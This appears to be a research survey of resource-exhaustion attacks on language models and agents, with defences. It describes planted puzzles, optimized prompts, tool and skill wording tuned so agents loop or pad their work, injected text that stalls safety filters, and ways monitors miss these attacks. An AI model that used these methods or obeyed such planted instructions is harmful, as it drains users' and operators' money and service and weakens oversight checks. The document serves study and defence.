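*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) applied the idea to chat models, using strings of mostly unrelated words that make the end marker less likely. To find such strings, an attacker needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which commercial services usually hide. *Crabs* (2024) introduced AutoDoS, a program that doesn't need these probabilities. It expands a simple question into a detailed prompt that leads to a long, redundant answer. In tests across at least 11 models, prompts made for one model often worked on others.

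### Needless problems in retrieved text

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users often can't see this text, but providers charge for it at the same rate as the answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that a stranger can lengthen this reasoning without contacting the service. The attacker plants a needless problem in a web page, document or code repository, with a pretext for solving it. When an agent retrieves that content, the model works through the problem and then answers the user's question correctly. The user sees nothing unusual, and whoever pays for the model gets a larger bill.

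The planted problem can use many tokens without being hard for people. Sudoku puzzles took three reasoning models an average of 21,080 tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to backtrack and try again.

Researchers usually report the effect as an amplification factor, the resources used under attack divided by those used for the same task without it. Kumar and colleagues measured factors of 13 and 46 on two sets of factual questions and 12 on a set of reasoning tasks. The same planted problem produces a larger factor on an easy question than on a hard one. A question about the first human on Mars took 384 tokens without the attack and 10,624 with it. At $270 per million output tokens, the researchers' figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, the cost would rise from 10 cents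 to $2.87.

Problems planted in skills, README files and code also increased coding agents' token use by up to 17 times. *OTora* (2026) describes a related attack that prolongs both an agent's reasoning and its tool use, and *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes one that spreads the extra work over a long chain of tool calls.

Someone who can send requests directly may not need a specially designed attack, because a hard competition problem can have much of the same effect. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports prompts that caused 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as ordinary questions, but only 1.56 times as much as problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

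### How ThinkTrap finds its prompts

ThinkTrap, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is an automated search for short prompts that lead to very long answers. The attacker has an ordinary account. They can send text, read the answer and count its tokens, but they can't see the model's internal workings, and they pay for every token the search uses. The search repeats five steps:

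1. The program draws several short lists of random numbers.
2. It multiplies each list by a fixed random matrix, which turns it into a much longer list with a block of numbers for each token of the prompt.
3. It replaces each block with the nearest token in the vocabulary of a publicly available model, which produces a prompt.
4. It sends each prompt to the target and counts the tokens in the answer.
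5. It adjusts the random draw to favour lists like those that produced the longest answers.

The matrix makes the search practical because ThinkTrap has to tune only 20 numbers. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a 20-token prompt corresponds to 81,920 numbers, which is far too many to tune by trial and error.

In June and July 2025, the researchers tested eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Mistral's Magistral and a model they call GPT-o4. They capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Four models, including Gemini and DeepSeek R1, reached that limit after a search that used 10,000 tokens, and the rest needed up to 100,000. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini and 44 cents for GPT-o4. ThinkTrap outperformed four earlier methods on seven of the models. On the eighth, Llama 3.2, a sponge-example search did better when the budget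 was very small.

These results don't demonstrate the "infinite thinking" in the paper's title. An answer of 4,096 tokens isn't especially long for a reasoning model, since the competition problems in *ReasoningBomb* led to an average of 12,338 reasoning tokens. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two answers that reach the limit, so on four of the models the search had hardly begun when it succeeded. Nearly random text may be enough to make those models write long answers.

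The prompts usually failed on models other than the one they were made for. Prompts made for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had adapted produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. Those prompts worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. An attacker would therefore generally have to repeat the search for each target, but the search is cheap enough that this is a minor obstacle.

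### What long answers do to other users

Li and colleagues attacked private servers to measure the effect on other users. They did not stress-test any commercial service, although the abstract could give that impression. Their main test used a small model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent 100 ThinkTrap prompts at ten per minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow, and let each answer run to 32,768 tokens.

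Each prompt kept the server working for about four minutes, so the number of answers in progress quickly grew:

10 prompts a minute × 4 minutes = 40 answers in progress

The server divided its capacity among the prompts it was running, which made each one slower, so more new prompts arrived before the old ones finished. Memory use on the busiest card doubled from 4 to 8 GB. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. It still answered some requests, very slowly, until it crashed again. On a larger private server with 16 Ascend processors, five prompts a minute made users wait up to 100 times as long and cut the server's output to as little as 1% of normal.

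A large provider spreads its requests over far more hardware, so one account sending ten prompts a minute would probably make no noticeable difference. The danger is greater for a university or company that runs its own model on one or two machines. An attacker with thousands of accounts might threaten a larger service, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

Limiting the length of answers gave little protection. A limit of 1,024 tokens hardly helped, and the server still slowed down with a limit of 256. It kept up only when the researchers cut answers to 128 tokens, which is too short for most uses. These results partly reflect how weak the server was, since ten ordinary 256-token answers a minute would presumably have slowed it too.

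The researchers also tested two defences on a server with eight Ascend processors. One stopped any answer that kept repeating the same four-token sequences. It delayed the collapse by only a few dozen prompts, because the answers repeated the same ideas in different words. It also slowed the server before the attack took effect, because it had to inspect every answer.

The other defence worked much better. The server generated up to 1,024 tokens of an answer, then paused it and moved to the next request in the queue. This kept any single answer from delaying the others for long, but legitimate users who needed long answers waited longer. Li and colleagues warn that several attackers acting together could still fill the queue.

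### A download that fills the disk

When an agent uses a model hosted by a provider, the provider's hardware generates the long answers. The agent's own program runs on a separate machine with limited memory and disk space, which an attacker can exhaust instead. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luo, Dai and colleagues studied how agents manage these resources. They found that agents commonly keep data after they have finished with it or set no effective limit on how much they store.

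One agent in the study downloads files so that it can summarize them. It stops each download after 30 seconds, which limits a file to about 300 MB, and it accepts only about ten requests per chat session. Both limits seem sensible, but the agent never deletes the files. Suppose it has 10 GB of free disk space, the amount the researchers provided when an agent's developers had not stated a minimum:

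10,000 MB ÷ 300 MB per download ≈ 34 downloads

34 downloads × 30 seconds = 17 minutes

An attacker asks for ten large files, opens a new session and asks for ten more. Each new session resets the request counter but leaves the old files on the disk. During the fourth session the disk fills up, and the agent can no longer save files for anyone. Every request looks like normal use. The attacker can also stop just before the disk is full, so that the next legitimate user's download fills it and that user appears responsible.

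Deleting the files when a session ends would fix the leak, but an attacker could still open several sessions at once. AutoGPT, a popular agent with a similar flaw, now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. But ten simultaneous tasks could still fill a 10 GB disk, so the operator also needs a limit on the total space used by all tasks.

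Memory can run out in the same way. Another agent kept every request, plan and tool result in memory until the session ended. By default, it sent none of this history back to the model, so the model's context window didn't limit the conversation's length as it normally would. An attacker could repeatedly ask for the full contents of a database until the agent ran out of memory.

### How AgentDoS finds these flaws

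Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a program that searches an agent's source code for such flaws and then tries to exploit them. It first lists every place where the code adds data to memory or writes to disk. For each one, it determines when the agent releases the space: at the end of the request, at the end of the session, or never. It discards places that users can't influence or that already have a size limit.

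AgentDoS then attacks a running copy of the agent. A language model reads the relevant code and the agent's instructions, and writes an ordinary request that should trigger the suspect operation. AgentDoS scores each request by how close it came to that operation and how much memory or disk space it used. Requests that have already been tried often receive a penalty. AgentDoS rewrites the highest-scoring requests and tries again. If the agent keeps data until a session ends, AgentDoS stays in one session so the data accumulates. Otherwise it starts a new session each time. It reports a flaw only when the agent stops responding.

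The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents and confirmed 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. By publication, 15 of the flaws had official vulnerability numbers, all in AutoGPT, SuperAGI and AgentScope.

| When the agent releases the space | Suspect places in the code | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the request | 1,566 | 17 |
| At the end of the session | 286 | 5 |
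| Never | 173 | 14 |

Places where the agent never releases the space were the most likely to lead to a confirmed flaw. About 8% of them did, compared with about 1% of places where it releases the space after each request. All 14 of those flaws involved files on disk, so reviewers with little time could start by looking for files that nothing deletes.

All 36 flaws that AgentDoS reported were real, but it may have missed many others. Luo and colleagues say it found 36 of 38 known flaws (94.7%). They found the other two by checking 103 of the nearly 2,000 places that AgentDoS had not reported. At that rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 39 flaws in all and found only about half of the total. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but 94.7% is probably too high.

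The test machines were also small. They had 4 GB of memory unless an agent's developers had stated a different minimum, and the researchers supplied files as large as 30 GB. A bigger server would take longer to fail. Still, a test cost about $44 in model fees per agent, so developers could afford to run one before a major release.

### Safety filters as bottlenecks

Many agents rely on a language model, rather than a person, to approve each action. This model is a safety filter, or guardrail. Before each action, it reads the conversation, the material the agent has fetched and the proposed action. It then writes an analysis and either allows or blocks the action. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code approve actions automatically in this way. The agent can't continue until the guardrail finishes, so an attacker can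 slow the agent by slowing the guardrail.

Zhou and colleagues did this by planting text that resembles the filter's own assessment procedure but lists many more risks to consider and steps to complete. The filter treated the text as part of its task and worked through it at length. The attack succeeds even if the filter correctly blocks the action, because the filter has already used the time and tokens.

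The researchers refined the text against one small, open filter and then tried it on seven other models. It made the filter's reasoning 13 to 63 times as long across all eight. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the new attack made the reasoning 27.7 times as long, while six earlier methods, including Engorgio, OverThink and ThinkTrap, lengthened it by at most 20%. The earlier methods mostly try to distract a model with a different task, but a filter tends to inspect a planted puzzle instead of solving it. Several of the models were old or small by the time of the study, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

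Zhou and colleagues also attacked filters in complete agent systems. In a web shopping test, hidden text on the pages raised the average time per check from 1.3 to 35 seconds. In a coding agent, text in a project's README file made the filter's reasoning 26 times as long on average. For a task with 15 actions, that would mean almost an hour of safety checks instead of about two minutes. The file stays in the repository, so it can slow the agent of every developer who later works on the project.

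When several agents share one filter, a document read by one can delay the others. In the worst case, a single check took over 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal, though the average slowdown in that system was at most about tenfold. Other agents waited around two minutes for their turn, and the whole system completed 23% less work. That is a serious delay, but the paper's abstract overstates it by describing such an attack as "paralyzing the entire system".

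One filter, ShieldAgent, resisted the planted text. It checks the actions of agents that control a desktop computer, and had been trained to give a brief analysis and a verdict. The researchers made it 14 times slower only by forcing it to keep writing after it would normally stop. The attacker in their threat model can't do that, because it requires control over how the filter runs. Training filters to give short verdicts therefore looks promising, although a brief analysis might miss subtler attacks.

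### When a check runs out of time

An operator can limit the time or tokens a filter may use, just as spending limits can stop an agent that runs too long. But the operator then has to decide whether to allow an action if its check doesn't finish. If it is allowed, an attacker can get dangerous actions through by exhausting the filter, and if it is blocked, the attacker can use the same method to stop the agent from working.

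Zhou and colleagues tried both rules in the shopping test, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten tasks. Under attack, it completed six when the system allowed actions whose checks had not finished and three when it blocked them. These differences are too small to show much about the success rate. With the permissive rule, the agent entered payment details and completed a purchase after 10 of its 11 checks had timed out. With the strict rule, the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

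The researchers conclude that the attacker wins either way, but the two losses are not equally serious. A user can retry a blocked purchase on another site, whereas an unchecked payment or shell command may be impossible to undo. Blocking is therefore the safer default for any action with lasting effects. An operator could let the agent keep reading pages while a person reviews the blocked action, or use a simple list of permitted actions until the filter recovers.

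Blocking by default does less damage when each agent has its own allowance of filter time, because a malicious page then stops only the agents that read it. If all agents share a single queue, the page can also delay agents that never visited it.

A conventional detector for prompt injection did less well. It gave the planted text a probability below 0.1% of being an injection, because the text reads like fluent safety guidance. Zhou and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the planted procedure more faithfully. In the shopping test, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9. The text wasn't optimized for either model, so an attacker who targeted DeepSeek-R1 directly might slow it more.

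## Beyond Max Tokens and Clawdrain: tools and skills that prolong a task

An agent that needs a tool's result can't finish until the tool returns it. Whoever controls the tool can make the agent do pointless work before returning the right result. The user still gets a correct answer, but the bill may be many times larger. A skill can have the same effect, because the agent follows the skill's instructions as it works.

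An attacker can publish a tool or skill that prolongs a task, or add extra work to one that people already trust. Each additional call makes the agent resend its growing transcript to the model, so total input rises faster than the number of calls.

### Breaking Agents: loops that stopped the work

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack on agents' loops, meant to make agents useless by trapping them in repetition, with no attempt to preserve the answer. The most effective method added a command to the user's request telling the agent to keep repeating its previous actions, which it could do until it reached its step limit.

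In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report results from 144 simulated tasks that used another language model in place of the tools. With the added command, the task failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for those based on GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for those based on Claude 2.

The command worked much less often when the agent came across it during a task. The researchers' email agent failed 90% of the time if the command was in the user's request, but only 20% if it was in an email the agent read. For an agent that analysed data files, the rate fell from 85% to zero. A tool provider who simply returned "repeat your last action" would therefore often have failed to disrupt the agent, at least with those models.

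Asking the model to inspect the request first didn't help much. It never flagged the looping command when asked about policy violations, and flagged it 20% of the time when asked about malfunctions in general. But users would have noticed the attack because their tasks failed. Later researchers looked for ways to waste an agent's resources while still letting it finish the task.

### A tool that delays its own answer

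*Beyond Max Tokens* describes a malicious MCP server that imitates a genuine one. It keeps the tool's name and eventually returns the genuine result, but it requests two extra pieces of information from the agent. One is a segment number, which makes the job appear to have several parts. The other is a "calibration sequence", a long list of whole numbers whose only purpose is to use up tokens.

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert a sum of money, and the agent picks the malicious server's currency tool. The exchange goes as follows:

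1. The agent calls the tool with segment number 1 and the full list of numbers.
2. If the list is complete, the server replies that the job is in progress and asks for the next segment, with the whole list again.
3. If the model has shortened the list, for example by writing "1–5", the server reports a format error and asks for the same segment again.
4. After the last segment, the server returns the converted sum.

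The list takes a lot of computation to produce because a model writes a tool call one token at a time, as it does an answer. The researchers let the model write up to 16,384 tokens at a time. They also gave a rival attack six tool calls to match their own, which suggests a ceiling of about 98,000 tokens per request. The highest average they measured was 90,298, so the totals depend heavily on the limits they chose.

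A stored hash of the tool's description would reveal a server that added these fields after the user approved it, but not one that included them from the start.

### Searching for wording that models obey

Some models skip segments or abbreviate the list, so the researchers wrote a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search to improve the server's wording. Each point in the tree is a version of the server's text, and each branch is a small edit made by a language model. There are 16 kinds of edit, such as a firmer request for the next segment or a clearer complaint about a shortened list.

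The program tries each version on a few requests and gives each trial a reward:

*r* = α*m* + β*ml*

Here *m* is 1 if the agent made enough calls in the right order and 0 otherwise, and *l* is 1 if its lists were long enough. The weights α and β are positive, and β ≥ α. A long list counts only if the agent also made repeated calls, so the program first gets the agent to repeat calls and then to write longer lists.

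To decide which version to develop next, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *C*√(ln(1 + *N*) / (1 + *n*))

where *Q* is the version's average reward, *n* is how often the program has tried it, *N* is how often it has tried the version above it in the tree, and *C* is a constant. The first term favours wording that has worked, and the second favours wording that the program has hardly tested. It saves successful versions as starting points for other tools and models.

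The search improved the attack more on some models than on others. On one benchmark, a handwritten version of the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time against Qwen-3-32B and used 37,425 tokens per request, while the optimized version succeeded 80.5% of the time and used 65,273. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the handwritten version already succeeded 88.5% of the time and used 71,032 tokens, so an attacker could do most of the damage without the search program.

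### Sixty thousand tokens for a simple request

The researchers tested six open models on 464 requests from two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request needed just one tool. The table shows the results for BFCL, which include the largest increase.

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Correct, normal | Attack worked and answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
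| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Across both benchmarks, the median increase was about 244-fold and the smallest was 65.5-fold. The median request used about 68,000 output tokens under attack. Mistral Large's 658-fold increase was so high largely because the model normally needed only 87 tokens. Under attack, it wrote fewer tokens than any other model. Seed-32B wrote more than 1.5 times as many tokens under attack as Mistral Large, but its increase was only a seventh as large because it normally wrote more.

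The last column may understate accuracy under attack, because it counts a run as a failure if the agent avoided the extra work, even if it then answered correctly. The gap from normal accuracy ranged from 2 to 19 percentage points, so most users would still have received correct answers, though the attack reduced answer quality for some models.

The attack also slowed work for other people who shared the hardware. The researchers ran 25 requests at a time on a machine with eight H200 processors, and the attack cut the speed at which it completed unrelated work by 35% to 66%. Energy use for the ToolBench requests with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours.

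The researchers ran these experiments in a simulator. They modified an existing agent framework and replaced the real tools with stand-ins that returned fixed results. They warn that agents in normal use, with several tools and longer tasks, might behave differently. For example, a working agent can often write and run a small program, which can produce a list of numbers using almost no resources.

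### Harmless-looking tools that form a circle

A server can also prolong a task while returning every result. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, gave agents 14 extra tools that each did something trivial. Five covered the stages of careful work: analyze, validate, refine, verify and finalize. Each of these tools' replies directed the agent to another stage, and the last tool's reply stated that the agent needed three to five cycles and should start again.

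Other tools included requests for repeated marker words, or for extras such as historical background and a list of practical applications. The tools' names look harmless, like those of ordinary aids to thorough work, but their replies are more suspicious because they contain instructions to make the next call "NOW". A reviewer who ran the tools in sequence would probably notice that the calls form a loop.

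Lee and colleagues first tried the tools on a simple research agent that also had 100 normal tools. Across six models and three sets of problems, the tools raised token use to a median of 4.3 times normal and a maximum of 14.6 times. On graduate-level science questions, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy. On programming problems, three of the six fell below 10% accuracy because they ran out of budget or spoiled a correct solution by repeatedly refining it.

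Adding normal tools didn't weaken the attack. On programming problems, GLM-4.7 used 14.6 times as many tokens when it had both kinds of tool, compared with 7.6 times as many when it had only the malicious ones. The researchers suggest that calls to normal tools between the malicious calls make the repetition harder to recognize.

They then moved to Qwen-Code, a coding agent that people use for real work, with 44 normal tools and seven problems from programming contests.

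| Model | Average tokens, normal | Average tokens, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22× |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 11× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× |

A few runs dominate these averages. GLM-4.6 went from 127,000 tokens to 123 million on one problem, a 971-fold increase, but its median increase across the seven problems was only 12-fold. The median for all 35 combinations of model and problem was 19-fold. MiniMax-M2 averaged about 8.1 million tokens and 50 minutes on each of five problems, presumably because something cut the runs off at that point. Some runs ended with no answer, which a user would notice.

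Blocking words such as "wait" and "verify", which often introduce another round of reasoning, can make models think more briefly, but it didn't stop the loops. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times as many tokens on mathematics problems, because the malicious tools increased the number of calls as well as the length of each step. Lee and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, since attacking a commercial service might have broken its terms. They didn't try stricter limits on calls.

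### Clawdrain in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the segment-and-list method on OpenClaw, which they installed and connected to commercial models as a normal user would. They put the instructions in a skill that makes the agent complete a series of "verification" steps, each with a list of numbers, before it gives the result the user wanted. The November 2026 version of the paper reports results for three models and three list lengths.

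| Model | List length | Input tokens | Increase in input | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No attack | 13,337 | | $0.019 |
| | 50 | 57,363 | 4.3× | $0.081 |
| | 1,000 | 91,556 | 6.9× | $0.120 |
| | 2,000 | 218,697 | 16.4× | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No attack | 54,011 | | $0.008 |
| | 50 | 149,523 | 2.8× | $0.022 |
| | 1,000 | 147,991 | 2.7× | $0.021 |
| | 2,000 | 154,844 | 2.9× | $0.023 |
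| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No attack | 60,593 | | $0.187 |
| | 50 | 256,792 | 4.2× | $0.800 |
| | 1,000 | 229,354 | 3.8× | $0.743 |
| | 2,000 | 310,394 | 5.1× | $1.011 |

Eight of the nine attacked requests returned the expected result. The exception was Claude with the longest list.

How the agents handled the lists explains much of the difference between models. DeepSeek wrote a script to generate the numbers early on, so a list of 2,000 used few more tokens than a list of 50. It still had to go through every step and send its transcript each time, which kept its input at nearly three times the normal amount. Gemini first wrote numbers itself, then switched to a script. With the longest list, its total output was 1,273 tokens, far too few to write out 2,000 numbers even once. Nearly all of its extra token use came from rereading the conversation while it coordinated the scripts and steps.

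Claude's recovery was the most expensive. It spent a long time on trial and error, and with the longest list it filled its context window. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation into a summary, and Claude continued but never returned the expected result. The user would have paid about a dollar for the failed request, which normally costs 19 cents.

Dong and colleagues also tried to defeat the scripts by adding a value that changed at each step, so an agent couldn't reuse an earlier list. DeepSeek read the new value and updated its script. This added coordination work but didn't force the model to write the numbers itself.

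The costs in the table are upper limits, because the researchers priced all input at the full rate. About 91% of Gemini's input in the most expensive run came from a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, that request would have cost about 6 cents instead of 29. The normal request would also have cost less, about 0.6 cents, so the attack would still have multiplied the bill by 11.

The 16.4 figure is also weak because its baseline is a typical request to the agent, not necessarily the same task without the skill. When the researchers compared a Gemini run with a matched request, they found an 8.9-fold increase, with nine extra model calls and 56 extra seconds. This comparison is closer to what an amplification factor should measure, although it uses only one pair of runs.

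### What an OpenClaw user could see

Even when the agent's answer is correct, the user may notice the extra minute and the tool calls that filled it, depending on how they run the agent. A chat program may list every call with its contents, and a user who saw long strings of numbers would have good reason to stop the run. A terminal that summarizes the agent's progress may show only short messages that make the steps look like normal work. If OpenClaw runs the task on a schedule, there may be nobody watching, and the evidence will be in the logs and the provider's usage records.

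Dong and colleagues propose a score for this. It is zero if the answer is wrong. Otherwise, it falls as the attack adds model calls, tool calls, repairs and time, each weighted by how visible it is in the interface. With everything visible, the Gemini run above scored 0.08 out of 1, while a DeepSeek run with about a third of the amplification scored 0.18, so the stronger attack was easier to notice by this measure. But the score is based only on the agent's activity, and the researchers didn't test whether people would notice the attacks.

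### Simulated and deployed results

The published increases differ by more than a hundredfold, partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Test | Setting | What the researchers counted | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Simulated agent and tools | Output tokens | 244× | 658× |
| Overthinking Loops, research agent | Simple agent, 100 normal tools | All tokens | 4.3× | 14.6× |
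| Overthinking Loops, Qwen-Code | Working coding agent | All tokens | 19× | 971× |
| Clawdrain | Working OpenClaw agent | Input tokens | 4.2× | 16.4× |

Counting only output overstates how much an attack raises the bill. In Clawdrain's normal Gemini request, output accounted for about 14% of the cost. Multiplying that output by 658 and leaving the input unchanged would multiply the bill by about 92.

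The simulated and deployed attacks differ less in dollars than in their amplification factors. At Gemini's price in the Clawdrain tests, the 68,000 output tokens of a typical simulated attack would cost about 68 cents. The most expensive Clawdrain run on Gemini added 27 cents. OpenClaw starts each request with thousands of tokens of instructions and context, so the same extra spending raises its cost by a smaller factor.

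Some of the remaining gap arose because the OpenClaw agents used scripts, whereas the simulated models had to write every number themselves. But Qwen-Code, also a working agent, produced the largest increase of all, so we can't conclude that working agents are generally safer. The important difference is that the circular tools have no natural end, unlike Clawdrain's steps. An agent caught in the circle stops only if the model ignores the tools or the software reaches a limit, which for Qwen-Code was 1,000 turns.

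The added cost per request is small enough to escape attention. At 1,000 requests a day, the worst Gemini case would add up to $267 a day before any caching discount, and the DeepSeek case would add about $15. A company would probably notice the Gemini increase on its monthly bill, but it might mistake the DeepSeek increase for ordinary growth in use.

### Why correct answers and plausible calls hide the attack

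Many of these attacks barely affect whether an agent completes its tasks, which is how companies commonly judge it. With the circular tools, MiniMax-M2's accuracy on science questions fell from 57% to 53%, a change that could easily pass for normal variation, while its token use rose almost elevenfold.

Monitors that read the agent's work don't do much better if they are looking for harmful content. *Beyond Max Tokens* asked the models to watch for suspicious behaviour in their own work, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the full record of each run. All three methods flagged the attack less than 3% of the time. They often flagged OverThink's planted puzzles, which have nothing to do with the user's request, whereas a list that a tool requires looks like part of the task.

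A monitor could compare each request's token use with the usual amount, but it needs a baseline for that model and task. In the Qwen-Code tests, Kimi-K2-Thinking used between 278,000 and 502,000 tokens per problem under attack, while GLM-4.6 used between 105,000 and 559,000 without an attack. A single alarm threshold for both models would either miss every attack on Kimi or go off during some of GLM's normal work.

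Checking each call separately fails for a different reason. A request to validate or refine an analysis is sensible on its own, but doing both for the tenth time is wasteful. To detect this waste, a monitor has to record the sequence of calls and check whether the task has advanced.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) shows that each part of such an attack can be ordinary. The attacker is a customer who pays a fixed subscription for an online business service, so the service pays for the agent's extra work. The customer submits a tool that reports whether the staff directory has finished synchronizing. They then ask the agent to create a channel for the whole team and to confirm, before finishing the task, that synchronization is complete.

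The tool reports the truth and never tells the agent to call again. But the directory may never finish synchronizing if people keep updating it, and the agent keeps checking even after it has created the channel. In one task, the number of calls rose from 5 to the limit of 200 in all three attempts. Without the tool, or without the request to confirm, the agent finished normally.

The tool reports completion immediately if a reviewer tests it while the directory is idle, and the request reads as though a careful customer wrote it. Yu and colleagues used language models to review both the tool and the request, and kept only combinations that passed both reviews. Every attacked run they report also passed the checks on the original task. The largest increase was 93.9 times as many requests to the service. That figure is a peak from selected tasks with a simulated directory, using a combination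 found by a program that searched for ones that worked.

Blocking every repeated call would interfere with legitimate work, since coding agents run the same tests after each edit and many jobs involve waiting for something to finish. A monitor could instead look for repeated calls that return nothing new. This would catch an agent that keeps receiving the same reply, but it could miss the directory tool, which also reports a number of pending updates that can change at every check. For such tools, the agent software could pause between checks without calling the model, and return the finished channel with a note that synchronization is still under way.

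## Persistent Billable State and Bounded Autonomy: limits on calls, tokens and spending

A limit stops the agent after a set amount of work, whatever the cause. Unlike a monitor that looks for wasteful calls, it doesn't have to detect whether the agent is making progress. The operator still has to decide what to count and how much to allow, and an attacker can exploit whatever the limit leaves out.

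### What each limit leaves open

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | How fast users can start work | How much work each request causes, and the total over a day |
| Output tokens per call | The length of one answer | The number of calls, and all the input |
| Steps per task | The number of rounds in the agent's loop | The size of each step, and any further agents it starts |
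| Total tokens per task | The text that models process for one task | The number of tasks, and charges for anything except tokens |
| Money per user or task | The charges that the software counts | Charges it doesn't count, and attackers with many accounts |
| Elapsed time | How long a task can run | Work done in parallel, and expensive calls made quickly |

Suppose an operator caps each answer at 4,096 tokens. An agent that makes 15 calls can still write

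15 × 4,096 = 61,440 output tokens

The cap doesn't cover input either. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and every answer goes back into the transcript, the formula for an agent's loop gives

15 × 2,000 + 4,096 × (15 × 14)/2 = 460,080 input tokens

At the full Gemini 2.5 Pro prices in the Clawdrain tests, the output would cost about 61 cents and the input about 58 cents. Tool results would add to the cost.

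A limit on requests per minute is even weaker for agents. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. If each request leads to 200 model calls, a user who sends ten requests a minute causes 2,000 calls a minute without exceeding the limit.

Operators need several limits at once, including one on the whole account. With only a cap of $1 per task, an account that runs 1,000 tasks a day can still spend $1,000 a day.

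The timing of the limit check also matters. Suppose ten agents share a budget with $1 left, and each is about to make a call that costs 90 cents. If they all check the balance before any has paid, they can spend $9. To prevent this, the software has to set aside money for each call before sending the call.

### Paying again for the same text

In *Persistent Billable State*, published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a tool the operator has already approved starts returning padded results. They gave GPT-5.5 a simple task that required retrieving three pages of a document. In some sessions, they added 400 tokens of useless text to the tool's results. The table shows how many more input tokens each later call used than the same call in a normal session.

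| Padding | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the first result only | 404 | 407 | 404 | 1,215 |
| On every result | 404 | 812 | 1,214 | 2,430 |

The first row shows that a tool can misbehave once, return normal results from then on, and still add to the cost of every later call. When the agent software removed the padding before the next call, the extra input disappeared. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions. The test was small, and the researchers had to discard the token counts from two sessions because of unexplained jumps, but the remaining counts match the calculated values almost exactly.

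The researchers then built six attacks. The simplest returns padding and a request to fetch the next page. The others vary the format, pass the agent between several tools, start small and grow, request long written analyses, or report low confidence and request more evidence.

The experiments covered 243 sessions, some of them harmless, on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio compares a session with its own first call, whereas an amplification factor usually compares it with the same task without an attack. A harmless session with four prompts of equal length would score 4. A short first prompt also inflates the ratio, since a session that begins with 100 tokens reaches 14,293 after about 1.4 million tokens of input.

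Among 69 attack sessions with known prices, the median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents, although those sessions used a different task.

When Zhang and colleagues compared four-step attacks with harmless sessions of the same length, the increase in cost was far smaller. The simplest attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. The attack that starts small had almost no effect on the cost with one provider and appeared to lower it with the other. Most of the extra cost in the longer sessions therefore came from keeping the agent working, as the quadratic formula would suggest.

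An attack can also be so blunt that the session ends early. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine sessions with the simplest attack ended within two steps, and their total input averaged 23 times the size of the first prompt. The attack that starts small averaged 386 times, because the model kept going.

### Shortening the history

The cost comes from text that stays in the transcript, so one defence is to remove old tool results. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks that required the agent to remember facts from earlier steps. With each of two providers, the agent completed only two tasks when the software deleted old results. When the software instead replaced each result with a short list of facts, the agent completed ten tasks with one provider and eleven with the other.

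On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 30% more than keeping the short lists. An ordinary program wrote the lists, so they required no extra model calls, and a malicious result couldn't cause a summarizing model to keep the padding. But the program needs rules for picking out the facts that matter, which are feasible to write for an order number or a date in a fixed field and much harder for a long web page.

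### Four limits, checked before each call

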